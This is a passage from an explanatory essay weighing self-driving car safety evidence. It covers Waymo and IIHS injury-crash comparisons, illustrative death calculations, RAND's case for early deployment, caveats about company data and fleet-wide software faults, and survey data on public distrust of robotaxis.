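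Waymo's running total and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues show similar percentage reductions in injury crashes (82% and 81%) but different numbers of crashes avoided. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its cars. The IIHS figures are 1.49 and 0.28. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported human crashes and gives more weight to dense areas, while Teoh and colleagues left out minor incidents. If people drive a million miles that Waymo's cars could have driven, the result is therefore about 3.1 extra injury crashes by Waymo's figures and about 1.2 by the IIHS figures.

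### An illustration in deaths

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses official 2022 data to give a US rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 100 billion miles of human driving (about 3% of a year's US total) would cause about 1,340 deaths.

If a system 20% safer than human drivers had driven those miles, there would have been 1,072 deaths, so leaving it unused results in 268 more deaths. Using a system 20% more dangerous than human drivers also results in 268 more deaths, for a total of 1,608. The death rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, and at 1.1 each mistake would result in 220 more deaths.

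As in the symmetrical example with the yes-or-no questions, the numbers of extra deaths match only because both systems differ from human drivers by the same amount over the same mileage. If a regulator withdrew the dangerous system after 10 billion miles, it would have caused about 27 extra deaths, while avoiding the safer system for 100 billion miles would still lead to 268.

### RAND's argument against waiting

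In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argued against keeping driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect. According to Waymo's summary of the study, RAND found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on some set of roads where driverless cars could do all the driving. The driverless cars available now would cause 10% fewer deaths, and those available in ten years would cause 90% fewer. Releasing the first cars now would save ten lives a year, or 100 by the time the better ones arrive. Waiting would gain nothing if the better cars arrived on the same date either way.

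Early release could lose more lives than it saves if it delays the better cars. In the example, each year of delay means 80 more deaths, so a delay of more than 15 months would outweigh the benefit of starting early. Such a delay is plausible. Teoh and colleagues say that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. But early release might instead make the better cars available sooner, because engineers can learn from what happens on real roads.

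Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state road-safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting human drivers' record. This is the deterministic standard again, and RAND's argument answers it well, but there are more careful reasons for hesitating about driverless cars.

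**Company data.** Waymo's researchers produced the peer-reviewed comparisons, and even IIHS had to use the mileage that Waymo publishes. However, companies must by law report their crashes, and Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage about threefold to explain the whole difference that IIHS found. Insurance claims also support the result: *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even the latest human-driven cars. The greater problem is that other companies do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's good record is little reason to trust their cars.

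According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so slower roads may explain some of the difference. But both comparisons excluded motorways from the human figures, and Waymo does a disproportionate amount of its driving at dangerous hours. The results are good evidence about the places where Waymo already operates, but much weaker evidence about snow or fast rural roads.

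Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about 3.6 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 7.5 billion miles for a 20% difference in deaths to be twice the typical chance variation. The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely but does not prove it, since a rare fault could cause a few very severe crashes.

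A software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, as in the Autopilot recall, whereas one person's bad habit affects one car. NHTSA (2026) is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis break speed limits in school zones. The allegation is unproven, but every car might share such a fault. Shared errors justify a stricter standard. Waymo's average pools many versions of its software, so it cannot guarantee that the next version will be as safe.

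How much this matters depends on how bad a fault is and how long it lasts. Suppose a fleet normally has a fifth of the human crash rate. A fault that raised the fleet's rate to twice the human rate would cancel a year's benefit if it lasted about 23 weeks, and one that raised it to 20 times the human rate would do so in about two weeks. Engineers would probably notice the second fault quickly, but less obvious faults can last for years. The Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied, for example, began in 2018, almost six years before the recall.

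Even if driverless cars reduce total deaths, it doesn't follow that any particular person should have to accept a machine's driving. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. For careful drivers with half the average crash rate, a car 20% safer than average would be 60% more dangerous than driving themselves, so refusing it would not be disuse. A car 68% safer than average would still be safer than those drivers. People may also reasonably prefer a risk that they control.

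This is a good reason to let people refuse a ride but a weaker reason to ban the cars. Pedestrians cannot opt out of encountering human drivers or driverless cars, and according to Waymo's figures, they are much safer around its cars. Someone who refuses a ride can also put others at risk, for example by driving home drunk instead.

### Unwillingness to ride and lack of access

In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, eDriving reports. Trust had been higher in 2022, at 15%, according to Kelley Blue Book. About six in ten of those surveyed in 2025 were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The 2025 survey questioned 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage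 points.

In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that U.S. drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars over the period. The most common worry was malfunction.

These answers measure attitudes, and most respondents had no opportunity to refuse a driverless car. When AAA ran its survey, nobody in the United States could buy one, and robotaxis served only limited areas. Even in the areas and years that IIHS studied, human drivers covered about 4,400 miles for every driverless mile. Nearly all the safety benefit that people there missed must therefore have been due to the small fleet, not to passengers turning down rides.

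A passenger disuses driverless cars only by turning down an available ride that would have been safer. People in a town without robotaxis are not disusing them, even if they distrust the technology. A passenger who could get a robotaxi but takes a human-driven taxi may be disusing it, unless the robotaxi costs more or takes longer to arrive. A city ban on a service that would have reduced injuries is also disuse, but by the officials who decided on the ban, not the residents who wanted to ride.

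The harm from refusing a driverless car also depends on how the person travels instead. Someone who takes a train or stays at home may prevent crashes by keeping a car off the road. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could lose their benefit to the population if they add enough traffic. With injury crashes 82% less frequent per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose. To measure how often people choose not to use driverless cars, researchers could offer passengers a driverless and a human-driven car at the same price and with the same wait, and record which they take.
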